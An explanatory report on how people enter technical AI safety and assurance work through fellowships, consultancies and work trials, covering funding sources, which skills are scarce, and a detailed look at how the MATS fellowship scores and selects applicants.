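# Building technical AI safety talent: fellowships, consultancies and work trials

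## What the three routes are and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments now spend money to speed up that growth, and they often look for people who already know machine learning. They bring these people in through three main routes. Fellowships train them under a mentor, consultancies employ them on paid projects for clients, and work trials test them on an employer's own tasks.

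### Safety work and assurance work

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI assurance is testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on claims about them.

Safety research and assurance differ mostly in who uses the result. A safety researcher who finds a new way to spot deception in a model's internal workings has succeeded once other researchers can reproduce the method. An assurance engineer works for a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic model, or for an insurer or a regulator. These clients will never open the code, but they want to know whether a specific claim about a specific system is true. So assurance needs a fixed version of the system and a written procedure that a stranger could repeat, and it goes better if the tester has no stake in a good result, whereas research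 can often do without all three.

Much of AI safety falls outside assurance, and vice versa. A training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users is safety work, but by itself it gives buyers no assurance. Few people who call themselves safety researchers would take on assurance work such as checking a bank's credit-scoring model against an audit standard.

The clearest overlap is model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, and what it tends to do, under set conditions. Suppose an engineer writes a test of whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. The same code may serve as research if she publishes the test with scores for several models, or as assurance if an AI developer hires her firm to run it on a new model and shows the result to a regulator. A machine-learning engineer who can run experiments and keep large computing jobs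 from crashing can therefore contribute to both fields.

### The three routes compared

A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded programme in which a person does research under a mentor, an established researcher who sets the project's direction and usually chooses the fellow. The fellow is not the mentor's employee. In a consultancy placement, a person works on a safety or assurance project for a client while another firm employs or contracts them. A work trial is a paid period, from days to months, in which a candidate works with a team before the employer decides whether to hire them.

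| | Fellowship | Consultancy placement | Work trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the person? | Usually nobody; the fellow lives on a stipend | The consultancy, on staff or on contract | The prospective employer, on a short contract |
| Who pays? | Usually a philanthropic funder, through the programme; sometimes an AI company | The client, through the consultancy's fees | The prospective employer |
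| Who supervises? | The mentor, with help from programme staff | A manager at the consultancy, within limits the client sets | The team the candidate hopes to join |
| What happens at the end? | The fellow has some research to show and looks for a job | The client has its results and the person starts another project | The employer makes an offer or turns the candidate down |

Take an engineer who has spent five years building fraud-detection models at a bank and wants to move into AI safety.

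Suppose she wins a place in the autumn 2026 round of MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships. MATS offered ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. She resigns from the bank or arranges unpaid leave. Her mentor, who might work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, decides what the project is about. A research manager on the programme's staff keeps the project on track but doesn't set its direction. The stipend stops in December. She has a draft paper, a reference and many new contacts, and she starts applying for jobs.

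A fellowship can go very well. Nina Panickssery joined the summer 2023 cohort of MATS under the researcher Evan Hubinger and published a paper on steering the language model Llama 2. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Anthropic then hired her as a research scientist, and she has since mentored fellows herself. This account comes from the MATS website, though, and programmes select their most successful fellows to feature.

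Our engineer draws a salary throughout the consultancy route. A firm that tests AI systems hires her for her existing skills and puts her on a contract, say for a hospital group that wants to know whether a triage model performs as its vendor claims. The hospital group pays the firm, and the firm pays her. Her manager reviews her work, but the hospital group decides what she tests and what she leaves out. After three months she delivers her report and moves to the next client, which could be an AI developer with a new model to evaluate or, if the firm's sales are poor, another bank that wants a fraud detector tested.

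A work trial normally requires a vacancy. For example, a candidate applies for an engineering post at a safety research group and does a work test, a short task that an employer sets candidates, usually to do at home. The group likes the result and pays her for two weeks to fix a real problem in its code alongside her potential colleagues. It then decides whether to make her an offer. Two weeks is too short to teach her much, but it lets her and the group learn about each other.

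In practice, people combine these routes. A fellow who finishes in December may well go through a work trial in January. When an AI company runs a fellowship, it pays the stipend, employs the mentor and is the fellow's most obvious next employer, so the fellowship looks a lot like a long work trial.

### From first course to first job

People who run these programmes usually describe the way into the field as a sequence of stages:

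1. An introductory course teaches the main arguments and the vocabulary; BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes free online courses that over 10,000 people have taken.
2. A skills bootcamp teaches the engineering, as ML4Good does in person for people early in their careers and as the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) does for those aiming at technical jobs.
3. A fellowship gives the person a first serious research project under a mentor.
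4. A job follows, at a research nonprofit, an AI company, a government institute or an assurance firm.

SPAR, a part-time online programme, is a smaller step that people can take before a full-time fellowship. Its operator, Kairos, says participants work with an experienced researcher for three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week. Our engineer could do that without leaving the bank. Kairos and MATS each describe their own programme as the largest in the field. SPAR takes more people, but MATS pays its participants to work full-time for ten weeks.

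People don't have to follow this order. An engineer with five years' experience may get little from a bootcamp's coding exercises but a lot from the introductory reading, because she can already code but is new to AI safety. Consultancies don't fit the sequence, because they hire people for their existing ability and leave them to learn the subject on the job. Work trials come last, just before the job, whatever the candidate did earlier.

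### How the programmes grew

Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found none older than AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder.

By contrast, MATS began in late 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students, under the name Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Early funding was modest. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists $316,000 in June 2022 for what was then an eight-week programme. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $1,538,000 for the third cohort alone. In an appeal to donors ahead of the 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS reported 100 fellows twice a year and asked for money to run a third round,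 the autumn round that our imagined engineer joined. By then, some of his former staff had left to restart the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, another organisation that trains people for the field.

The earlier stages of the sequence also grew. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and had 400 people on its first AI safety course in 2022. Kairos started in mid-2024, took over SPAR, and expects to accept well over 500 people in the current round.

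AI companies got involved gradually. Their researchers mentored fellows on other organisations' programmes, which gave the companies an early look at possible recruits, and Anthropic now runs its own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows programme. Kairos and Constellation estimate, according to 80,000 Hours, that all the research programmes together will train around 2,000 fellows in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field a year earlier.

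### Who pays, and how much

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship placement with that team. That total covers all kinds of grants the team made, but not the money for Kairos, BlueDot and ARENA, which came from a different team that works on building capacity in the field. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the training and also supports research groups that hire its graduates, so if it decided to spend less on AI safety, there would be fewer candidates and fewer jobs at the same time.

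Other philanthropic money is easier to see on the research side. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and runs events to bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours also names Longview Philanthropy as a funder of this kind of work. Grants to the training programmes vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy gave ML4Good £114,504 (about $140,000) for its bootcamps. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, citing the funder's own entry, records a grant of £845,790 (a little over $1 million) to ARENA in January 2025.

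AI companies pay in several ways, most of which don't appear as grants. They fund their own fellowships, hire consultancies to test their models, and pay for work trials out of their hiring budgets. They also keep paying employees who spend time mentoring fellows; MATS does not pay its mentors. One contribution whose size is public is the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows that the fund supports research projects, so it trains people only as a by-product. Governments matter mainly as employers, as with the UK's AI Security Institute, and as possible clients for assurance work.

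Thomas-Walters puts the total for talent programmes so far at "at least $70 million", but her figures for Kairos ($50 million) and BlueDot Impact ($35 million) alone add up to $85 million. She was most likely counting money already spent, since the Kairos grant pays for future work. Either way, the programmes have raised more than $70 million.

Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving for two years. Only part of this will pay for training technical people, because Kairos also supports university groups, runs workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, and plans an incubator for new organisations.

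The BlueDot figure is out of date. It matches BlueDot Impact's earlier description of its work, from when it was still headquartered in London and said it had trained 5,000 people. BlueDot now reports having raised $71 million, twice as much. A little over a third of that appears in a funder's public records. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, lists $25,649,888 over three years for BlueDot's general support, which fits the $25 million BlueDot says it raised in 2025. BlueDot also teaches AI governance and biosecurity. It has passed on $12.6 million as grants to other people and projects, so adding up the field's income organisation by organisation could count some of the same dollars twice.

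On current figures, Kairos and BlueDot have raised $121 million between them, much of it for things other than technical training. That total excludes MATS, which claimed in a reply under Thomas-Walters's audit to have the most money of all the programmes she looked at.

Four of the 17 entries on her list are Kairos and three programmes it runs. Two more, the Horizon and Talos fellowships, prepare people for policy jobs. None of the 17 is a consultancy or an employer's work trial, and nobody appears to have published a comparable total for either, since client fees and hiring budgets are private.

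## Which skills are scarce, and at what level of experience

A field can lack people who could do the work, jobs for them, or experienced staff to supervise them. People call all three a talent shortage, but each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a safety research group has money to hire six engineers, but its one senior researcher can supervise only four. If only two good candidates apply, the group is short of people, and a fellowship that trains two more will lead to both being hired. If thirty good candidates apply, the group hires four and leaves two salaries unspent. It is short of supervisors, so training another candidate doesn't help. If the group had those thirty candidates and a second supervisor, but money for only four salaries, it would be short of jobs. A newly trained candidate could then be hired only by taking a job that someone equally good would have had, which is called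 displacement.

A fellowship is most useful when the field is short of people, but it takes up supervisors' time because every fellow needs a mentor. A consultancy has its own managers and is funded by its clients, so it can employ people whom research groups can't, provided it has found experienced staff itself. A work trial helps an employer identify the candidate who needs little supervision. This matters most when there are many applicants and few supervisors, though someone senior has to oversee the trial.

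### Many fellows, few supervisors

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, covering everything she could find from roughly the past three years on hiring and training in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, a range close to the estimate from Kairos and Constellation and probably derived from it. She still concludes that the field is short of senior researchers and research managers, and perhaps of security specialists.

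She also writes that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that at least a few governance fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for. Both claims rest on her own research, which she had not yet published. SPAR, however, accepts more than 8% of applicants, since Kairos received 6,000 applications for the program's 500 or more places.

A low acceptance rate shows that a programme is popular but is weak evidence of anything else. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says that many of the extra ones were poor, although the number of strong ones also grew. Unfilled places are more informative, because if a programme rejects nearly everyone and still has room, either very few applicants are good enough or the selectors can't tell who is. Żurek suspects that both are partly true. Reviewers with thousands of applications to read have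 little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

The number of mentors also limits how many fellows programmes can take. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows a year would need almost 1,700 mentor places, but the field had little more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Some mentors serve in several cohorts, and other programmes give each mentor more fellows, so there could be enough mentors, but with few to spare.

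Żurek's evidence for the shortage of senior people comes mainly from two sets of employer interviews, so her review is not a third source of evidence. John Teichman of MATS conducted the more detailed set at the end of 2025, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom worked on technical safety. He reports that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations that have the money to hire therefore still can't take on people who need teaching, and they hire people who can work alone. A bad hire would take up the supervision time they are trying to save, so they trust candidates who have already worked with somebody they know. This makes it hard for newcomers to get a job with an established researcher, because they need to have worked with one already. Fellowships offer the people they admit a way round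 this.

Teichman calls his work a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. He found an exception in some larger organisations, which had room to supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. MATS has a stake in the subject, since it trains junior researchers and asked for donations in the same article. That is a reason to be wary of Teichman's claim that fellowships are crucial to hiring, but less of a reason to doubt that employers struggle to absorb juniors, since that finding is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

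The other set, from BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, is less well documented. BlueDot staff spoke to "10+" hiring managers in research, policy and communications, but published neither an exact number nor a method. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. The article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course to anyone who lacks the background. Still, BlueDot and Teichman agree that employers prize independence.

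Independence isn't quite the same as seniority, though. BlueDot's managers would accept "a few impressive projects" in place of a long career. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of 38 leaders that Barnes ran with Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours. Several of them said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired, except in technical research, which is what most fellowships teach. The people they found hardest to hire were sought for things other than machine-learning skills: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

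In technical research, the scarce skill is what Teichman's interviewees called research taste, which means knowing which questions are worth pursuing, how large a project to make of them and when to drop one. It is hard to show on a CV. Research management is a different skill, and Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Demand for it seems to depend on an organisation's size. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 interviews from 2024, divides researchers into types, including "iterators", who run experiments within an existing line of research, and "amplifiers", who make other researchers more productive. AI companies' safety teams and the smallest research groups most wanted iterators, while groups of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers, presumably because their founders could no longer supervise everyone. Training programmes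 need research managers too, so expanding a programme to relieve the shortage makes it slightly worse at first. MATS has advertised for research managers, and Kairos is now hiring them for SPAR.

### What job adverts can and can't show

Żurek also counted the skill labels on three years of AI safety and security adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board, in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). Research was the most common skill overall, at 43%. At AI companies, however, information security appeared in 48.7% of 645 adverts, ahead of software engineering (39.2%) and research (37.1%). Few training programmes teach AI security, so this looks like a gap.

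The gap may be smaller than the percentage suggests. 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and a board that covers security will list many security jobs. A count of adverts also measures how often employers look for a skill, even if they can fill each job within a week. Employers can hire security specialists from banks, software companies and government, but people with five years' experience managing AI safety researchers can only come from within the field.

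*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open posts at eight safety organisations, using data taken directly from employers' hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Of these, 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority. Only 11 posts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

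There were only four entry-level posts compared with 2,000 fellows, but counting vacancies on a single day overstates the share of jobs that are slow to fill. If employers advertise one junior and one senior post every month, and the junior post takes one month to fill while the senior one takes six, there will be one junior vacancy and six senior ones on any given day, even though employers are hiring equal numbers of each. So the skew could mean that employers want few juniors, or that they hire plenty and fill those jobs fast. The snapshot also covers only eight organisations, and many jobs never appear on a public page.

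### Experienced people who can't get in

If employers are desperate for experience, experienced people ought to have an easy time getting in. Many of them report the opposite.

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) drew on seven interviews and one written reply from staff at safety organisations, mostly in governance and field-building. Here "generalist" covers operations, programme management and research management. The interviewees said the shortage was of senior people, and that the most reliable way into the field was to know somebody.

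The interviewers then spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, with an average of 15 years' work experience, and to seven more people on the hiring side. One professional had gone through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals said they could no longer justify the effort. Jobs still stayed open for months, even though one employer had received 670 applications for a single post and another said that every round turned up at least 20 candidates who looked qualified straight away.

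This suggests that employers may also be failing to recognise good candidates who apply. Several interviewees who hire described screening for familiarity with the AI safety community, for example by which events a candidate had attended, and some found it hard to judge a career in government or consulting. But the 18 professionals are a skewed sample. Most came forward in response to the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, and the interviewers did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. They worked in law, policy, communications and operations as well as technology, so their trouble is weak evidence of how an experienced machine-learning researcher would fare. Employers also have some reason for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did well.

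The argument for mid-career routes is that teaching AI safety to a manager is much quicker than teaching management to a recent graduate. Several interviewees in the first article thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. But one reader who had run a small AI safety organisation thought weeks would be enough only with a great deal of individual mentoring, which probably nobody provides. Mid-career entrants would then also need time from the same supervisors, at least at the start, though they should make up for it sooner than recent graduates would.

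The argument is stronger for management and engineering than for research. The engineer from the bank is close to what BlueDot's managers described, since she can turn a vague requirement into a working system, but she is a beginner at safety research. Frontier AI companies have jobs turning safety research into working products, and Teichman says these need years of industry experience, but the companies fill them largely from their own engineering staff. A ten-week fellowship would put her back among the students. She might do better in a job that pays her for engineering while she learns the rest.

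Programmes for people like her are few and short. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes Lateral Workshop, a fully funded three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move, and Kairos plans its own mid-career workshops. Three days may be enough for someone to decide whether to leave a job, but not to learn how to supervise research. Żurek found nothing for senior people on the scale of the university groups that bring in students.

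### Whether AI reduces the need for juniors

AI systems now do much of the coding that used to occupy junior researchers. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and that they were moving towards agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks without step-by-step instructions. This might help beginners, because a person who codes slowly can now run experiments quickly. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, coding agents lower the engineering barrier to AI research, and demand is beginning to shift away from iterators.

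Teichman's interviewees thought that, in engineering, the tools helped senior engineers more than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices and corrects an agent's bad design, but a junior often accepts it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. If so, a junior with an agent may need more supervision than one without, because she produces more code for a senior colleague to check. At the end of 2025, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Agents have improved considerably since then, so this could happen sooner.

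However, Kairos now estimates that its best early-career people take five to nine months to start contributing to the field, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years, and it has become keener to support them. The estimate covers only those Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR's participants, and Kairos runs the programmes it is assessing. It attributes the change mainly to urgency rather than better tools, as people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to start sooner.

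Employers may want fewer juniors overall even as the very best ones get going faster than before. If so, a fellowship should probably admit fewer people and push them harder to choose their own questions, since agents are taking over the work of carrying out a mentor's experiments. But an organisation that hires only seniors and stops training juniors will spend less time on supervision now and have fewer people able to supervise in five years, because senior researchers start out as juniors. How much that matters depends on how long one thinks human researchers will go on doing this work. Employers who expect it to end soon have little reason to train beginners.

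### Assurance has a different labour market

Almost none of this evidence concerns AI assurance. The interviewees mostly worked at safety organisations and AI companies. Unlike assurance firms, which depend on clients, many of these employers depend on philanthropy.

The UK assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people, around ten times as many as 80,000 Hours counted working full time on serious risks from AI worldwide. The two counts measure different things, since much of assurance falls outside AI safety. But an industry of that size has managers who can supervise beginners, so it can hire them without relying on well-known researchers. The UK government also plans to turn assurance into a recognised profession.

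Illinois's SB 315 will create new demand for auditors by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Because the audits recur, a firm can hire permanent staff to do them. The number of jobs depends on how many companies the law covers and how deep an audit goes. If it covered twenty companies and each audit took five people three months, the work would occupy 25 people full time. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which makes them easier to find and perhaps to trust but doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

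AI companies have also promised to host outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators will need to test some of the most capable AI systems, which few people in the wider assurance industry have done, so they will more likely come from the small group of researchers that fellowships and safety organisations are already competing for.

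The need for independence shrinks that group further. An evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company she is testing or be hoping for a job there. Yet many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at an AI company or from a mentor who works at one. So the assurance field could have plenty of staff to check credit models but hardly anyone suitable to test Anthropic's models. There don't seem to be any published vacancy figures to confirm this, and a pledge made a month ago is too recent to have produced any.

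### The data that would settle it

Interviews with employers show what they believe they lack, and job adverts show what they ask for, but neither shows what happened when they tried to hire. Researchers could learn this from records of how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise the same post, and why searches end without a hire. Each kind of shortage should produce a different pattern in these records.

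| What the field lacks | Time to fill a post | Posts advertised again | Why searches fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Long at every level | Many | Too few applicants could do the work |
| Jobs | Short | Few | They rarely do; employers turn away people they would gladly have hired |
| Supervisors | Short for the few junior posts, long for senior ones | Mostly senior posts | Good juniors applied, but nobody had time to supervise them |
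| Ability to judge candidates | Long, despite many applicants | Many | Employers rejected people who then did well elsewhere |

Some of this would be easy to collect. AIS Hiring Snapshot already takes its data directly from employers' hiring systems, so repeating the count every week would show roughly how long each advert stays up. Repeated adverts are harder to interpret. Żurek could not tell from the job board's records when an employer had advertised one job twice or used one advert to fill several, and a second advert may just mean that the first hire went well and the team wants another.

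Only employers know why a search failed. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about programme participants and job applicants, with consent. It could show whether people rejected by one employer later did well at another. For every search they abandon, employers would still have to add how many applicants could have done the job and why they hired none of them.

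## How a research fellowship selects and trains people

A research fellowship depends on its mentors. At MATS they are volunteers, so they can quit if a round of fellows disappoints them. MATS therefore has to find people its mentors want to work with, and these aren't always the people who would gain most from the training.

### Mentors come first

MATS picks its mentors before its fellows. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80.

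MATS staff can't judge every branch of AI safety research, so they relied on advisers to rate the applicants. They listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 joined. These 12 came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The median applicant received ratings from four advisers. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 out of 10 or more, and accepted some people between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, MATS also considered ratings from its research managers and former fellows.

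MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. It lets a small staff cover many subfields, but outsiders can't easily check it. MATS published the advisers' fields but not their names, and one reader replied that it was hard to judge anything from such totals. The complaint seems fair, because twelve people's opinions about good research shaped what 80 newcomers would work on. In that round, researchers who study the internal workings of models made up a smaller share of those chosen than of those who applied, while those who work on evaluations and on overseeing AI systems made up a larger share.

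Although the field is short of supervisors, MATS turned some away because it could support only a limited number of fellows and some mentor applicants fell below the advisers' bar. The 223 places were the total that mentor applicants said they would like, and raising the limit to that number would have meant accepting weaker mentors.

A mentor with a paper to finish gets more help from a fellow who can run experiments in the first week than from one who needs six weeks of teaching. So a programme that lets mentors choose their fellows will lean towards people who are nearly ready for a job, some of whom might have found one without the programme.

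### Choosing the summer 2026 cohort

Until recently, each mentor or group of mentors at MATS reviewed its own applicants. MATS tried a partial central review for its ninth cohort and a full one for its tenth, which ran in summer 2026 and which MATS calls cohort 10.0. The process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more broad research tracks. A language model then removed those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991 of the original 2,203.
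2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a score. This left 804 people. Of these, 638 had applied to the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems.
3. Applicants chose specific "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors showed some interest in 519 of them, for example by setting a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

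These are MATS's exact counts. Its shorter summaries put the number of people sent to mentors at about 600, which is roughly the number in the empirical track alone. The first screen removed only one applicant in ten. Scoring removed 60% of the rest, and mentors then declined to rank three quarters of the people who reached them. 5.7% of applicants got an offer, about twice the rate Żurek gives for many fellowships.

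For the empirical track, MATS calculated the score like this:

Score = 0.50·RS + 0.35·TE + 0.15·SS

TE = 0.50·MLE + 0.30·SWE + 0.20·Math

RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics. Before adding everything up, MATS multiplies the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant has direct experience with the streams' research, 0.85 if the experience is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

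Suppose an applicant gets 8 for research, 7 for machine-learning engineering, 6 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. (MATS scores run from 0 to 4, but a ten-point scale is easier to follow.) Her technical execution score is 3.5 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 6.3. With direct experience, her overall score is 4.00 + 2.205 + 1.05, or about 7.26. Adjacent experience would lower her research grade from 8 to 6.8 and her overall score to 6.66. With distant experience, her overall score would be 5.66.

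An applicant can't easily make up this loss through engineering. Raising her machine-learning engineering rating from 7 to a perfect 10 would add 0.53 to her score, less than the 0.60 she loses for having adjacent experience. The engineer from the bank is at a disadvantage because research skills make up half the score, she has done little research, and fraud detection is adjacent to AI safety at best.

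MATS also let some people through by other routes. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 applicants advanced because of a strong coding test, and mentors ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 were trainees of Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. All 14 had failed the second stage, yet mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. These groups are small, but they show that selecting by score alone would have excluded people whom a mentor was happy to take.

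### How well the scores predicted later performance

The figures come from a website with 31 analyses of MATS's selection, generated on 10 May 2026. The site doesn't name its author, but MATS almost certainly produced it. The analyses use application records and confidential ratings that MATS holds, and they end in recommendations for its next round. One page, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, also mentions that somebody called Sanyu re-ran the grading on old applications, and MATS lists a Sanyu as the staff member who runs its application process. It isn't clear which member of staff wrote the site. The tables are more useful than the commentary, which contradicts them in a few places.

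MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the score with mentors' choices, which is the easiest check to make. When one empirical-track applicant was ranked by at least one mentor and another by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But most of the low scorers never reached a mentor, so no mentor could have ranked them. Among applicants who did reach one, the figure falls to 68%, so the score helps somewhat at that stage but still orders about one pair in three incorrectly.

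The exact weights hardly matter. MATS set them by judgement, and its *Are the composite weights right?* found that giving all five grades equal weight worked just as well. The analysis also found that the weights that would best have matched the mentors' choices were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine-learning engineering.

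This result is surprising because people in the field say they want machine-learning skills. Mentors may still care whether a fellow can train a model, since everyone in the sample had already passed a screening score that rewarded this skill. The three technical grades also probably overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mentors who work on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills, while those who study models' internals favoured mathematics and research. A single formula averages these preferences, so it suits no group perfectly.

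It matters more whether the people MATS selects go on to do good work. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings when MATS did the analysis, so nobody has yet tested the new score against them. For the three cohorts before it, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the application measures combined accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings.

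Even those figures probably overstate how well the model predicts, because MATS fitted it to between 55 and 67 people per cohort and then tested it on the same people. With a sample of 57, five columns of random numbers would account for about 9% of the variation on average, as much as the real data did in the first of the three cohorts.

MATS only has ratings for people it admitted, which creates a bias in the other direction. If a programme admits only people who are excellent at either coding or research, the weak coders it admits will all be excellent researchers. Coding ability may then look useless or even harmful among its fellows, although it would have mattered a good deal among all the applicants.

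This is a reason to be careful with the finding MATS is most confident about. Applicants used to take a commercial coding test called CodeSignal, and their scores predicted quite well who got in. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the scores of those admitted had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings in three consecutive cohorts, and a slightly negative one in two of them. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, since the test takes applicants' time and doesn't help distinguish between the people who get in. But the finding doesn't show that applicants who did badly on the test would have done as well in the program as those who were admitted.

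Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a large stream within MATS and give applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no relation between MATS scores and task results among the 87 people who completed it. The companies' choices followed the task results. The six people who got offers from the stream averaged about 32 points on the task, compared with 22 for those rejected afterwards, while their MATS scores were almost the same as everyone else's. The same caution applies here, because all 87 had already done well enough to be invited.

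References may be a little more informative. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation later received ratings averaging 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. The difference disappeared once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account. MATS still recommends pointing these references out to mentors, because applicants with them are more likely to be ranked. Doing so would make it easier to choose people already known in the field and harder for others to enter it through a fellowship.

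It's too early to say whether language models grade applications better than people do. When MATS applied a simplified version of its automated grading to two older cohorts, the grades predicted mentors' ratings much less well than its human reviewers' scores had. MATS calls this comparison unfair because it didn't run the full version. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of their application unless a form or work test allows it, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns that those who do may be disqualified.

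MATS accepts that selection will stay noisy. It thinks it can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If so, many applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff are about as good as those who got in. MATS (2026) also found that repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got past the early stages. Some had presumably improved in the meantime, but perhaps only the stronger ones reapplied.

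### Twelve weeks of research

The new autumn round brings MATS to three cohorts a year, and its terms have changed with each of the latest three:

| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August | 28 September to 4 December | 19 January to 10 April |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 in total | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month |
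| Compute budget | $12,000 | $8,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |

All three include housing, meals and travel. MATS advertised a summer stipend that works out to $1,250 a week, and fellows who start in January will get $1,600 a week. The computing budget has grown much faster than the stipend. A technical fellow in MATS's winter round can spend more on computing in one month than a summer fellow could in the whole programme, and well over twice her stipend for the same month.

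With three rounds a year, people who are rejected or can't leave their job yet have a shorter wait for the next one. But the rounds now overlap. Winter applications closed on 6 September, three weeks before the autumn fellows started, so staff are choosing one group while they look after another. MATS says it moved to three rounds to expand its capacity for research and training, but adding rounds doesn't give mentors more time.

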